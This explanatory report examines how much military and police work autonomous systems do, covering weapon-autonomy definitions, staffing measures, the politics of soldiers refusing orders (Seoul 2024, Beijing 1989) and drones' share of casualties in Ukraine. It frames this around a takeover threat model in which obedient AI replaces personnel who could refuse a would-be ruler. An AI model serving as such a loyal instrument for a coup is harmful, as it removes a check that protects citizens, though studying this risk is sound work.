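# How Much Military and Police Work Autonomous Systems Do

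## What counts as a machine doing a soldier's or officer's work?

Armies, police forces and border services use uncrewed systems, which are vehicles, aircraft or vessels with nobody aboard, for part of the work that soldiers and officers used to do in person. A human operator steers some of these machines from a distance, and others run partly or wholly on software. How much of the work they do, and how much of it they do without an operator, affects casualties and budgets. It also affects politics, because a ruler who governs by force, or a group that wants to seize power, needs people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI more broadly capable than humans could end this dependence, because leaders could replace their personnel with AI systems loyal only to them and would then not need human supporters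 for a coup. Judging how far present machines have moved in that direction requires knowing what they do and how many people it still takes to run them.

Armies supply their troops, find the enemy (reconnaissance), strike, hold ground and plan operations. Police officers patrol, carry out surveillance, make arrests and control crowds, and border guards watch for people crossing and stop them. Some of these jobs suit machines much better than others. A camera on a mast can watch a stretch of border all night, but a person still has to detain anyone who crosses. Holding ground is also awkward for machines because it combines several jobs: staying in a place for weeks, seeing who approaches and being able to stop them.

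### Degrees of autonomy

Lawyers and defence officials have defined autonomy mainly for one function, the strike. CNAS (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes an attack as a sequence of steps that military people often call a "kill chain". A person or machine must detect a possible target, track it, identify it, rank it against other targets, decide when to fire and guide the weapon to the target. Engineers can automate any one of these steps and leave the rest to a person, and the American military has also fielded munitions that handle the whole sequence after a person fires them. Autonomy therefore comes in degrees, and four are enough for most purposes.

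Under remote operation, a person at a distance steers the machine and makes the decisions. For example, a crew on the ground flies the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed American drone, and decides when to shoot. Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, describe drones as remote-controlled robots that can perform particular subtasks alone, such as surveillance.

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen. It is useful mainly because the radio link to the pilot tends to fail, or the enemy jams it, as the drone gets close. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target). Earlier versions could keep pursuing a selected target after losing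 the data link, although human operators gave up control only for the final dive.

With supervised autonomy, the weapon itself picks targets and attacks them while a person watches and can step in. Warships carry close-in weapon systems that work this way, with rapid-fire guns that track incoming missiles and shoot at them. Navies automated this job because missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve every shot. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, notes that the user of such a system can cancel or suspend an attack. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor in real time, and armies typically aim them at objects such as missiles, radars and warships.

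Full autonomy means that nobody approves the target or needs to be watching. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects, attacks and destroys enemy radar transmitters. Just Security considers it arguably an autonomous weapon under the American definition. A crew decides when to launch a Harpy and where to send it, but nobody chooses the particular radar it will hit.

Bareis and Bächle, by contrast, call fully autonomous weapons largely a conceptual possibility. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because they mean weapons completely beyond human control, while a Harpy attacks only one narrow class of object in an area that people chose. The Harpy's kind of autonomy matters more for counting who is needed, because a weapon can make some people unnecessary while still under human control.

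A machine's degree of autonomy depends partly on how people choose to run it. Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. The company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", meaning a supervisor with a veto. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, reported by Just Security, that when an Altius has found a possible target, the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. The academic literature calls this having a person "in the loop". The drones could run as autonomous weapons but reportedly run with less autonomy, and a reader could not tell this from a brochure.

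Outsiders can also struggle to establish afterwards how someone operated a weapon. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya the year before, in which Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones and other weapons had hunted retreating forces. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes the panel's finding that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Some analysts concluded that the Kargu-2 had acted with full autonomy. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. The quoted passage describes how the weapons were programmed but does not identify a strike in which no person chose the target, so it is weaker evidence than its fame suggests.

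### Two official definitions

Most writers start from the U.S. Department of Defense's definition. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. The wording goes back to the directive's first version, from 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text drops the word "human" before "operator", but the change makes little difference because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

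Under the glossary's definitions, an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, such as a ship's close-in gun, still counts as autonomous even though a human can veto its attacks. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This category includes weapons with terminal guidance. It also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, provided that their crews use tactics that make it likely that the chosen targets are the only ones in the seeker's view. The crew then chooses the targets by pointing the missile at the right patch of sea or ground at the right time.

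The American definition is difficult to apply at the limits of a "specific target group." The U.S. Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a general class such as every tank of one model. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the drones search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Whether the strike was autonomous depends on whether the operator or the software selected those tanks, and the text of the directive does not settle that.

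The ICRC defines autonomous weapons in very similar words, as those that, after activation, "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". It also describes how they work. Sensors detect a signal such as heat, movement, shape or weight, the weapon compares it with a generalised "target profile", and a match triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon therefore does not know exactly who or what it will hit, or when, or where. Such weapons do not require artificial intelligence, and the technology can be crude.

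A landmine fits the description, because a footstep or a vehicle's weight sets it off after the person who laid it has left. The ICRC therefore counts mines as autonomous weapons, though "unsophisticated" ones. The US Department of Defense's core definition is nearly word for word the same as the ICRC's and, read alone, might well cover a mine, but the scope section of Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, so a count of autonomous weapons would include every minefield under the ICRC's definition and none under the directive.

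Mines also show that an autonomous weapon can make soldiers' work easier without replacing them. A minefield decides, in the crude sense above, whom to kill, and no one has to be present. But it cannot detect whether the enemy is clearing a path through it, and armies normally keep it under observation and cover it with fire.

Both definitions also leave out most of the functions listed earlier. The ICRC paper excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a predefined target. It also excludes decision-support systems (software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve) and does not cover law enforcement. The American directive does not cover unarmed platforms. Both therefore leave out a ground robot that drives itself to a trench with water and ammunition and a police drone that follows a car with its camera, though either may be doing work that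 used to take a person.

### Three measures

Because the weapon definitions cover so little of the work, it helps to measure tasks directly, with the same three quantities for every function.

- **Presence share** is the fraction of a task that goes ahead with no person at the place where it happens.
- **Decision share** is the fraction of a task's decisions that software makes without a person's approval.
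- **People needed** is the smallest number of people whose cooperation the function requires, including operators, maintainers and suppliers.

Presence share measures how far machines have taken people out of danger. It is the easiest of the three to observe because it only requires counting missions by crewed and uncrewed vehicles. It does not measure whether fewer people are needed.

Decision share is harder to measure, partly because people disagree about what a decision is. Counting target by target is more informative than counting by who launched the weapon. If no person approved a target, or the specific group it belonged to, software made the decision. A supervisor who could have stopped a shot but didn't has not approved it, so the shot counts towards the decision share. The ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch a weapon and carry out the attack, whatever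 the weapon then does. That seems right as a point about legal responsibility, but using it to count would make the measure useless, because every weapon, even a Harpy, would have a decision share of zero.

Human approval can also be nominal. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the National Defense University in Washington, argues that operators keep the authority to decide but in practice become supervisors. Software filters the information, ranks the options and presents a short list, while the pace of operations leaves less time to think. The essay also expects people to question a system less once it has proved fast and consistent. It reports no experiment of its own and gives no figure for how much approval is nominal. But its argument means that software can do most of the choosing even when a human signs off on every strike and the software's decision share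 is counted as zero.

The number of people a task requires is the measure that matters most for the political question. An army may employ more operators than that, in which case some of them can refuse without any effect. The number also has to include people far from the scene, such as the mechanic who changes a robot's tracks, the technician who keeps the radio link working, and the staff of the firm that supplies the batteries. It also depends on how long the job lasts, because a force can do without its mechanics for a night but hardly for a year.

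An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a brigade makes 100 supply runs a day to its forward positions. At first it needs 110 people, with a separate driver for each run and ten mechanics to maintain the vehicles. The brigade then buys ground robots and uses them for 90 of the 100 runs, with a separate operator steering each robot from a shelter in the rear. The robots break down more often than trucks, so the brigade now has 15 mechanics. Each run involves ten decisions, such as when to leave, which track to take and whether to stop when a drone appears overhead. Later the brigade installs better software, which makes six of the ten decisions on every robot run. It keeps one operator per robot at first, then gives each operator ten robots to oversee.

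| Invented arrangement | Presence share | Decision share | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers make all 100 runs | 0% | 0% | 110 |
| 90 robot runs, one operator per robot | 90% | near 0% | 115 |
| The same, with software making six decisions in ten | 90% | 54% | 115 |
| The same software, one operator per ten robots | 90% | 54% | 34 |

Buying the robots raises presence share from zero to 90%. This is an enormous change for the 90 people who no longer drive under fire, and robots could accurately be said to do nine tenths of the brigade's supply work. But decision share is near zero, because people steer the robots all the way, and the brigade needs slightly more people than before (five more). If the operators refused to work, 90 of the 100 runs would stop, just as they would have if the drivers had refused.

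The software then makes 540 of the day's 1,000 decisions, or 54%, but the brigade still needs 115 people because it keeps one operator for each robot. The need for people falls only when one operator can look after several robots. If each looks after ten, nine operators replace 90, and the total drops to 34: nine operators, ten drivers for the remaining runs and 15 mechanics. Presence share rises to 90% when the robots arrive and stays there when the brigade's staffing needs fall by 81 people.

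The smaller group still has some power, because one operator who refuses now holds up ten runs instead of one. But a commander who needs nine operators can choose them carefully and watch them closely, which is much harder with 90.

### Why an average over functions misleads

Averaging such figures across every function, as in "machines now do 80% of the army's work", doesn't show how much a force depends on its soldiers. In an invented force with the five military functions listed at the start, supply, reconnaissance, strike and planning could all continue if every unwilling soldier walked out, but holding ground would stop completely. The average is 80%, yet an operation that requires all five functions would fail as soon as the soldiers on the ground refused, so the force would depend on them as much as it did before.

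Let *a* be the fraction of a function that would continue without the people unwilling to take part. When every function is indispensable, the force can do no more than its weakest function allows, so the relevant figure is the lowest value of *a*, not the mean. In the example, the lowest value is zero. Raising the other four functions from 90% to 100% would raise the mean, but the force would depend on those people as much as before.

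An average also depends on how the analyst divides up the functions. If an analyst splits reconnaissance into three entries, for drones, ground sensors and satellite pictures, the same force has six automated functions out of seven, and its score rises from 80% to 86% even though its machines do the same work.

The functions a force cannot do without depend on its purpose. An army at war needs supplies every day. Plotters who mean to take a capital over a weekend can probably rely on supplies already in the barracks, but they may have to arrest ministers, occupy buildings and face crowds in the street. The number of willing people they must find would therefore depend much more on whether machines can make arrests than on whether robots can carry ammunition to trenches.

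The number of people a function still needs also matters. If the function is indispensable, whoever gives the orders still depends on those people, however much of the other work machines do. But needing 40 people restrains a ruler less than needing 40,000, because he may be able to find 40 who will do anything he asks.

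## How has needing soldiers and police restrained those who seek power?

A ruler who depends on soldiers faces what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. He needs an army to defeat outsiders such as rebels and mass protest movements, but the same army can overthrow him. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) notes that military and government elites have ousted most dictators, and that nearly 60% of autocratic regimes never faced a major nonviolent protest campaign.

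Soldiers and police can also bring down a ruler by defecting, which means refusing to carry out orders. Some disobey openly, desert or change sides. Others shirk, turning up but doing as little as they can.

### Two ways for an army to be disloyal

Older theories of the guardianship dilemma focused on coups. They predicted that a ruler would keep his army weak unless he faced a strong threat from outsiders, in which case he would build a competent army and accept the risk of a coup. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, added a second form of disloyalty to the model, in which the army can refuse to defend the ruler.

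On this reasoning, a ruler chooses between a competent army and a less capable one tied to him personally. If an uprising threatens him, the army can fight for him, seize power itself or stand aside. Its choice depends largely on what would happen to it under a new government. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact because the new rulers also need one, so it has little reason to shoot people to save the old ruler. Officers who owe their posts to him can expect to lose everything if he falls, so they have more reason to defend him.

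This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the argument. Suppose an army's position is worth 10 to its officers if the ruler survives and nothing if they fight for him and lose, and that fighting reduces their payoff by 1 whether they win or lose. A competent army defeats an uprising 90% of the time, so fighting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. A loyalist army wins only 60% of the time, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

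| Invented case | Fight | Seize power | Stand aside | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent army, moderate opposition | 8 | 5 | 9 | Army stands aside and the ruler falls |
| Loyalist army, moderate opposition | 5 | 1 | 0 | Army fights and the ruler survives 60% of the time |
| Competent army, radical opposition | 8 | 5 | 2 | Army fights and the ruler survives 90% of the time |

In the first case, the officers don't want to stage a coup, yet the ruler still falls. This illustrates Paine's main point that dictators fear competent armies mostly because those armies can do well without them. The third case is his exception: a competent army will fight if the opposition is radical enough to threaten everyone in the regime's elite. The ruler gains from having built a competent army only in this case.

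An earlier paper, *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015), reached a conclusion more favorable to rulers. In its model, a ruler who knows how severe a threat is can always find a mix of benefits and constraints that keeps the army loyal, although the constraints sometimes make it worse at fighting. In both models, because soldiers might be disloyal, the ruler has to give them money or privileges or accept a weaker army, even if no soldier ever disobeys.

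### Why soldiers join the side they expect to win

A coup usually divides the army, which these models treat as a single actor. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied how officers choose sides during the hours when nobody knows who will win. He relied heavily on interviews with participants in coup attempts in Ghana. Singh argues that a coup is closer to a coordination problem than to a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins. Officers badly want to avoid both fighting their comrades and ending up on the losing side, so each tries to do what he expects the others to do.

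An officer who wants to be on the winning side may join a coup he opposes. Let *q* be the probability he gives to the coup succeeding. Being on the winning side is worth 1 to him, being on the losing side is worth 0, and he gets a bonus *b* for staying with the government because he prefers it. He joins the coup if *q* is greater than (1 − *q*) + *b*, which simplifies to *q* > (1 + *b*)/2. If *b* is 0.2, he joins once he thinks the coup has more than a 60% chance. But *q* depends on what he expects other officers to do, and they are making the same calculation about him. The same army can therefore unite behind either the plotters or the government, depending on what its officers come to believe in the first few hours.

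Plotters therefore try to make success look certain. They seize the broadcasting station and announce that they have already won, because every officer who hears the broadcast knows that other officers have heard it too. A small group can take over a country this way even if most soldiers disagree with it. A visible sign of failure can also make a coup collapse while most of its troops are still unhurt. On Singh's account, the need for soldiers restrains plotters less because soldiers have moral objections than because each soldier acts on what he expects the others to do.

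### Seoul, December 2024

Late on 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, and the general he put in charge banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. It was an attempted self-coup, an illegal seizure of power by a sitting leader. The constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of the assembly's 300 members demand it, so Yoon needed soldiers and police to keep the number voting to end it below 151. Police closed the gates and several hundred soldiers, many of them from special forces, went to the building. Members climbed over the fence while staff piled furniture against the doors. At about 1 a.m. all 190 members present voted to end martial law. The troops soon began to withdraw, and Yoon gave in before dawn.

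South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It found that he had told the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, and others to break down the doors and drag out the people inside before the assembly had a quorum. Yoon's side denied that he had ordered the removal of lawmakers. Troops had not carried out the order when the assembly voted. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command, the army's garrison for Seoul, testified that his superior had ordered him to bring lawmakers out. Cho said he had told reinforcements to wait across a bridge over the Han River.

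Another colonel in the same command, Kim Moon-sang, controlled access to the restricted airspace over the capital. By his own account, he held back permission for the special forces' helicopters because nobody would explain what the flight was for, and the soldiers arrived roughly 40 minutes late. The operation needed his cooperation even though he was nowhere near the assembly.

The court concluded that the assembly was able to vote in time because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police performed their duties passively. In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison.

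Officers had an obvious reason to say afterwards that they had been reluctant, and prosecutors charged several senior commanders over the operation. The plan was also rushed and secret, so some of the soldiers' slowness was probably confusion. Still, armed special forces could have forced their way past furniture and office staff much faster than they did. Most of the reluctance took the form of delay, which is hard to punish on the spot because an officer who asks for clarification has not refused an order. The delay also fits Singh's account, since the vote publicly signalled to every soldier that the attempt was failing, and live broadcasts let each of them know that the others had seen it too.

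South Korean soldiers have not always held back. In May 1980 paratroopers from the Special Warfare Command, which Kwak later led, killed civilians in Gwangju for generals who had seized control of the army the previous December.

### Beijing, 1989

In Beijing too, the first attempt to use troops failed. China's leaders declared martial law on 20 May 1989 to end weeks of protests centred on Tiananmen Square. Crowds in the suburbs surrounded and stopped the army's columns and talked to the soldiers. After a few days the troops pulled back. One of the army's most important commanders, Major General Xu Qinxian of the 38th Group Army, had refused to lead his men into the city.

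The leadership removed Xu, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. It also brought in many more units from other parts of the country, until it had assembled about 200,000 soldiers. On the night of 3 June the 38th Group Army, now under other officers, led the advance from the west and fired on the crowds blocking its way. The Chinese government put the number of dead at about 300, including soldiers, while other estimates run as high as several thousand.

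Yoon had a few hundred soldiers at the assembly and about two and a half hours before the vote. China's leaders had two weeks to replace Xu after he refused and to call up armies whose soldiers had not spent days talking to protesters. Xu's refusal mattered little because the party had other commanders and troops. Chinese leaders also treated the protests as a threat to communist rule itself, which is close to the exceptional case in which Paine expects a competent army to fight.

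### How often refusal decides the outcome

Two cases cannot show how common either result is. The best-known statistical estimate comes from Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008). They assembled data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede. They counted a campaign as a success if it had a discernible effect and achieved its stated goal within two years of ending. They also recorded, as a yes or no, whether the security forces had a large-scale, systematic breakdown in carrying out orders, which did not include isolated desertions.

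When governments used violence against a campaign, such defections more than quadrupled its chances of full success. That estimate controls for foreign support, sanctions, the type of regime, the length of the campaign and whether it was nonviolent. Defections made almost no difference to the chances of a limited success, such as partial autonomy.

However, many campaigns succeeded without defection, which occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that officials and other civilians can abandon a regime while the army stays formally loyal, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989.

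The estimate also can't establish how much defection contributed to campaigns' success. Soldiers who join the side they expect to win will defect when a regime is already collapsing, and the dataset can't show whether the defection or the collapse came first because it has only one observation per campaign, taken from its peak year. Stephan and Chenoweth call their causal claims tentative for this reason. They also say the sample's major limitation is a bias, since campaigns that a government crushed at the very start rarely enter the records. Soldiers may have obeyed most reliably in those campaigns.

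Crabtree and Holbein (2026) challenged part of this work in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, which re-examined the book that grew out of the project, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), *Why Civil Resistance Works*. They say that the book misreported some results and that modest changes to the statistical model alter others. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists an August 2026 working paper by the two of them whose title calls the evidence "surprisingly strong". The dispute is mainly about whether nonviolent campaigns do better than violent ones. Even if they have no general advantage, nonviolent campaigns could still gain a great deal when the police stop obeying.

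Researchers have also disagreed about whether peaceful protest makes soldiers more likely to defect. Stephan and Chenoweth expected that it would but found no significant effect. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) reported that nonviolent tactics were much more likely than violent ones to lead to defection. To reconcile these findings, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates argue in *Disaggregating Defection* (2025) that earlier measures lumped together acts with different drawbacks for a soldier, who may have to weigh the drawbacks of repressing people, fighting and getting out. When they separated the types of defection, nonviolent campaigns were more likely to produce shirking, public criticism of the regime or support for the opposition, and withdrawal of support from the regime. Desertion and changing sides were more likely during violent campaigns.

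That pattern makes sense, because a soldier facing an armed rebellion may die if he stays and can join a rebel unit if he leaves, while a soldier facing a crowd can just not shoot. As in the earlier data, though, the campaigns chose their own methods, so protesters may stay peaceful in places where they already expect soldiers to hold back.

### How rulers have blunted refusal

Rulers have long tried to arrange their forces so that soldiers and police are less likely to refuse orders, or so that refusal matters less, often by dividing them. A ruler who fears a coup may set up separate armed bodies so that one can fight another, which political scientists call counterbalancing. Another government may divide its forces so that each can specialise, for example with an army for foreign wars and a gendarmerie for riots.

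In *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, Dworschak (2020) argues that specialisation makes soldiers less likely to defect, because well-trained and well-equipped troops expect to win. He studied 928 campaign-years, each covering one campaign in one year, from 144 campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006. His index of specialisation is 2√*j* plus the sum of the squares of each force's share of total personnel, where *j* is the number of separate forces. A country with a single force scores 2 + 1 = 3. A country with five forces scores almost 5 if the largest has 70% of the personnel and the others split the rest equally.

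In a country where the risk of a coup is close to the lowest in Dworschak's data and other characteristics are average, the predicted probability of defection in a given year of a campaign falls from 76% to 14% as the index rises from 3 to 5. Peace Science Digest, in *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?*, presents this simply as the result for an average country. At the median coup risk, Dworschak's published coefficients imply a smaller fall, from roughly 41% to 16%. Where the risk is high, he estimates that more divided forces defect more, but he is less certain of that (83%) than of the reduction at low risk (98%).

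These are predictions from a statistical model, and no government in the data reorganised its forces as an experiment. More than a third of the campaign-years had no recorded value for defection, so the model estimated those too. India accounts for all the highest scores on the index, and leaving it out weakens the effect slightly. Dworschak counted only soldiers and police who changed sides and openly supported the opposition. That definition excludes delays like those in Seoul, so specialised forces might still shirk.

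Tunisia illustrates his argument. President Habib Bourguiba kept a well-funded army and separate forces trained for internal unrest. The army resented being called out against riots in 1978 and 1984 but obeyed. His successor, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, kept the army small and poor, and in 2011 the first units to defect were among those least equipped to face large protests.

Rulers who divide their forces for fear of a coup can make a mass uprising more dangerous to themselves. In *Military Defection*, Dahl (2016) found that defection was more likely under rulers who had used a broad set of measures to protect themselves from their own forces. She suggests that this helps explain why regimes that look extremely stable can suddenly collapse.

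A ruler can also fill the senior posts with people who would lose their positions if he lost power. Chin and colleagues measured this across all dictatorships from 1946 to 2010. Their index is based on whether the ruler has loyalist paramilitary forces, directly controls the security services, controls senior appointments, promotes officers based on personal loyalty, and purges them on the same basis. When the index rises by one standard deviation, the yearly risk that a major nonviolent campaign begins falls by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points, from an average of 3.8%. If a campaign begins, regimes that score higher on the index repress it more harshly, mostly in its first year, and are less likely to give way to democracy.

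Chin and colleagues compared changes within the same regime over time, and their result on protest held when they added any of 40 other variables. Even so, dictators choose when to promote loyalists and may do it once their opponents are already weak. The study also measured repression by country and year, so it cannot show whether a particular unit obeyed an order that another would have refused.

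In Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko stacked the security forces with loyalists and put his eldest son on the country's Security Council. During the protests of 2020 and 2021, the forces arrested at least 30,000 people and showed no sign of wavering. But favouring some units can alienate the others. In Libya, Syria and Yemen, the security forces split in 2011, leading to civil war or stalemate.

Foreign guards are a much older solution. They have few ties to the local population and often nowhere to go if their employer falls. When a crowd stormed the Tuileries palace in Paris in August 1792, many French National Guardsmen joined it, while Louis XVI's Swiss Guards fought and most of them died. In Libya in 2011, a former mercenary who had served under one of Muammar Gaddafi's sons said that his unit dispersed protesters in Tripoli by killing three or four people at the front. Such a force does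 not need to be good at war because, as Chin and colleagues point out, shooting unarmed people tests loyalty far more than skill. For the same reason, the claim that machines could remove the restraint altogether centres on their obedience.

Rulers can also buy soldiers' loyalty, but only while they can keep paying, and someone else may offer more. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, the well-paid bodyguard of Rome's emperors, murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder.

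### When armies use the same power for themselves

The Praetorians show that a ruler's need for soldiers does not reliably protect everyone else, because soldiers who can refuse to defend a government can also replace it. In July 1958 Iraq's monarchy mobilised troops to support King Hussein of Jordan, who feared that a revolt in Lebanon would spread. The units instead marched on Baghdad, staged a coup and killed the royal family.

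Even soldiers who side with a peaceful revolution may later threaten the new government, because they keep their weapons and have learned that they can decide who governs. In the *Journal of Peace Research*, Sean Paul Ashley examined nonviolent revolutions between 1945 and 2013 and found that security-force defection made later coups and civil wars more likely and left the new regimes less democratic. Defection may be more common in states that were already fragile, which would explain some of the difference. But the finding fits what happened in Egypt, where the army let President Hosni Mubarak fall in 2011 and removed his elected successor, Mohamed Morsi, two years later.

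## How much of the killing in Ukraine is done by aerial drones?

In Ukraine, the person who kills a soldier is usually flying a drone from several kilometres away. By Ukraine's own figures, drones caused about 70% of Russian casualties in September 2026. The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) calculates that share from two official counts. Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russians killed or irrecoverably wounded that month, and drones caused 32,739 of those casualties.

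The defence ministry says it has video of every drone hit in its count, but nobody outside Ukraine has verified the totals, and Russia publishes no comparable figures. The closest thing to an outside check is a NATO official's estimate that Russia had lost 455,000 soldiers in 2026 by about the start of December. Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026) relays this estimate from the Kyiv Post. Ukraine's ministry attributed more than 320,000 casualties to drones by 17 November, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026). Dividing the ministry's count by the NATO official's estimate again gives about 70%. The true share could be higher, because the drone count stops two weeks earlier and leaves out light wounds. But NATO may rely partly on Ukrainian reports, so the two totals may not be fully independent.

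### Where the other estimates come from

The most widely repeated estimate is that drones cause 70–80% of casualties, but it is based on little evidence. In *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations, Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) write that drones' share of casualties rose from under 10% in 2022 to 70–80% by 2025. Their footnote cites only an interview with a Ukrainian captain who commands an uncrewed systems platoon. They cite the same interview for their statement that drones lead 70–80% of combat "in selected sectors", which is a different quantity. Reuters then repeated the study's casualty figure as "up to 80%" in *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). The captain may well be right, but the Reuters article is not additional evidence for his estimate.

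The best evidence on Ukrainian losses is medical, and it is less precise. Interia's *Front zmienił się nie do poznania. "Mniej niż dwa procent żołnierzy* (January 2026), citing Business Insider, reported that under 2% of soldiers reaching Ukrainian hospitals had gunshot wounds and most had blast injuries. Origo's *Amputáció, pánikbetegség, vegyi sérülések* (2026), citing the German newspaper Die Welt, reported that staff at a treatment point in eastern Ukraine attributed about 90% of wounds to fragments.

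These figures make it very unlikely that bullets cause most wounds, but they don't distinguish drone wounds from artillery wounds, because shells, mines and drone warheads all produce fragments. *Pattern of blast injuries. A Systematic Review* notes that the few studies of injuries in Ukraine do not yet report in detail how the explosions happened. Hospital data also cover only the people who reach a hospital, and the chief doctor of one in Kharkiv told Reuters that evacuation now takes more than three days on average. A soldier shot at close range in a forward trench may never get there, so the 2% figure probably understates the share of casualties caused by rifles.

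Drones may also cause a larger share of deaths than of casualties, because they stop the wounded from being evacuated. A Ukrainian medic says in the Kyiv Independent's *In Ukraine’s drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive* (2026) that Russian troops send drones as soon as they hear the word "evacuation" on the radio. If a shell wounds a man and drones then keep his rescuers away until he dies, a count by weapon would attribute his death to the shell.

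Ukraine's defence ministry claimed in July 2026 that drones strike around 90% of Russian targets, according to *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026). Of the figures on equipment, this one needs the most care. The ministry's targets range from air defence systems to vehicles, ground robots and other drones, and a cheap quadcopter counts the same as a tank, so the 90% does not show what fraction of Russia's tanks or guns drones destroyed. LostArmour, a pro-Russian website that collects videos of strikes on Ukrainian equipment, recorded just over 1,800 strikes in 2024 by the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition. About 1,300 of them were against artillery. The videos show what Lancets attack but not what share of Ukraine's losses they cause.

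### What the other weapons still do

Russian firepower, mostly artillery, caused more than 70% of Ukrainian losses in 2022, according to *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London. Artillery is no longer the main cause of losses, but both sides still use it. The defence analyst Michael Clarke told Forces News in August 2026 that Russia fires 10,000 to 15,000 shells a day and Ukraine 3,000 to 4,000. In 2024 Russia was firing about 45,000 a day.

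Much of the artillery fire supports drones. In 2024, Russian units attacking a Ukrainian gun typically first shelled its position to pin down the crew. They then sent Lancet drones one after another until one hit. If they all missed, the units could fire laser-guided shells. Casualty counts record only the weapon that hit last, so they leave out the weapons that made the hit possible. These include mines, which during Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive immobilised vehicles that drones and other weapons then destroyed.

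Glide bombs, which Russian aircraft release 40 to 70 kilometres from the target, can wreck fixed positions that small drones cannot. The largest weigh three tonnes and may bring down a building even when they miss it. According to a Ukrainian count that Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite, published in December 2025, Russian aircraft dropped almost 44,000 in 11 months, or roughly 130 a day.

Infantry still take and hold ground, mostly in small groups. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, attributes the difficulty of manoeuvre to drones combined with artillery, crewed weapons and prepared defences. Attackers have to cross open ground, where drones can find them, to dislodge the defenders on the other side. Without those defenders, they could advance with far less exposure, and the drones would have fewer people to kill.

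### One FPV attack from detection to strike

An FPV drone is a small aircraft that its pilot steers by watching video from its camera. Another drone usually finds its target first. A reconnaissance pilot keeps a quadcopter over a stretch of the front and watches its video. If he sees two soldiers enter a line of trees, for example, he reports their position and sends the picture to a command post.

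A commander there checks that the two soldiers are not from his own side, decides whether they are worth using a drone on and gives the job to an FPV crew. In the crew's shelter, a munitions preparer fits the explosive charge. A technician checks the battery and the control link, then sets the drone out for launch. The link may be a radio or a thin fibre-optic cable, which unwinds behind the drone and which the enemy cannot jam.

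The FPV pilot puts on video goggles and flies the drone towards the trees. Its camera shows little of the surroundings, so a reconnaissance pilot, who can see both the FPV drone and the target through a second drone overhead, guides him in. Some FPV drones have terminal guidance, which steers them over the last stretch. The FPV drone's picture cuts out when it explodes, and the reconnaissance drone stays overhead to film the result. The commander uses that video to decide whether to send another FPV drone.

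Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite a pro-Ukrainian source's estimate that 43% of FPV missions ended in a hit, about 31% failed because of jamming, and another 10% failed because the charge did not go off. At that rate, a hit takes more than two flights on average. The figures date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the wider use of fibre-optic cable has probably reduced the losses to jamming since then.

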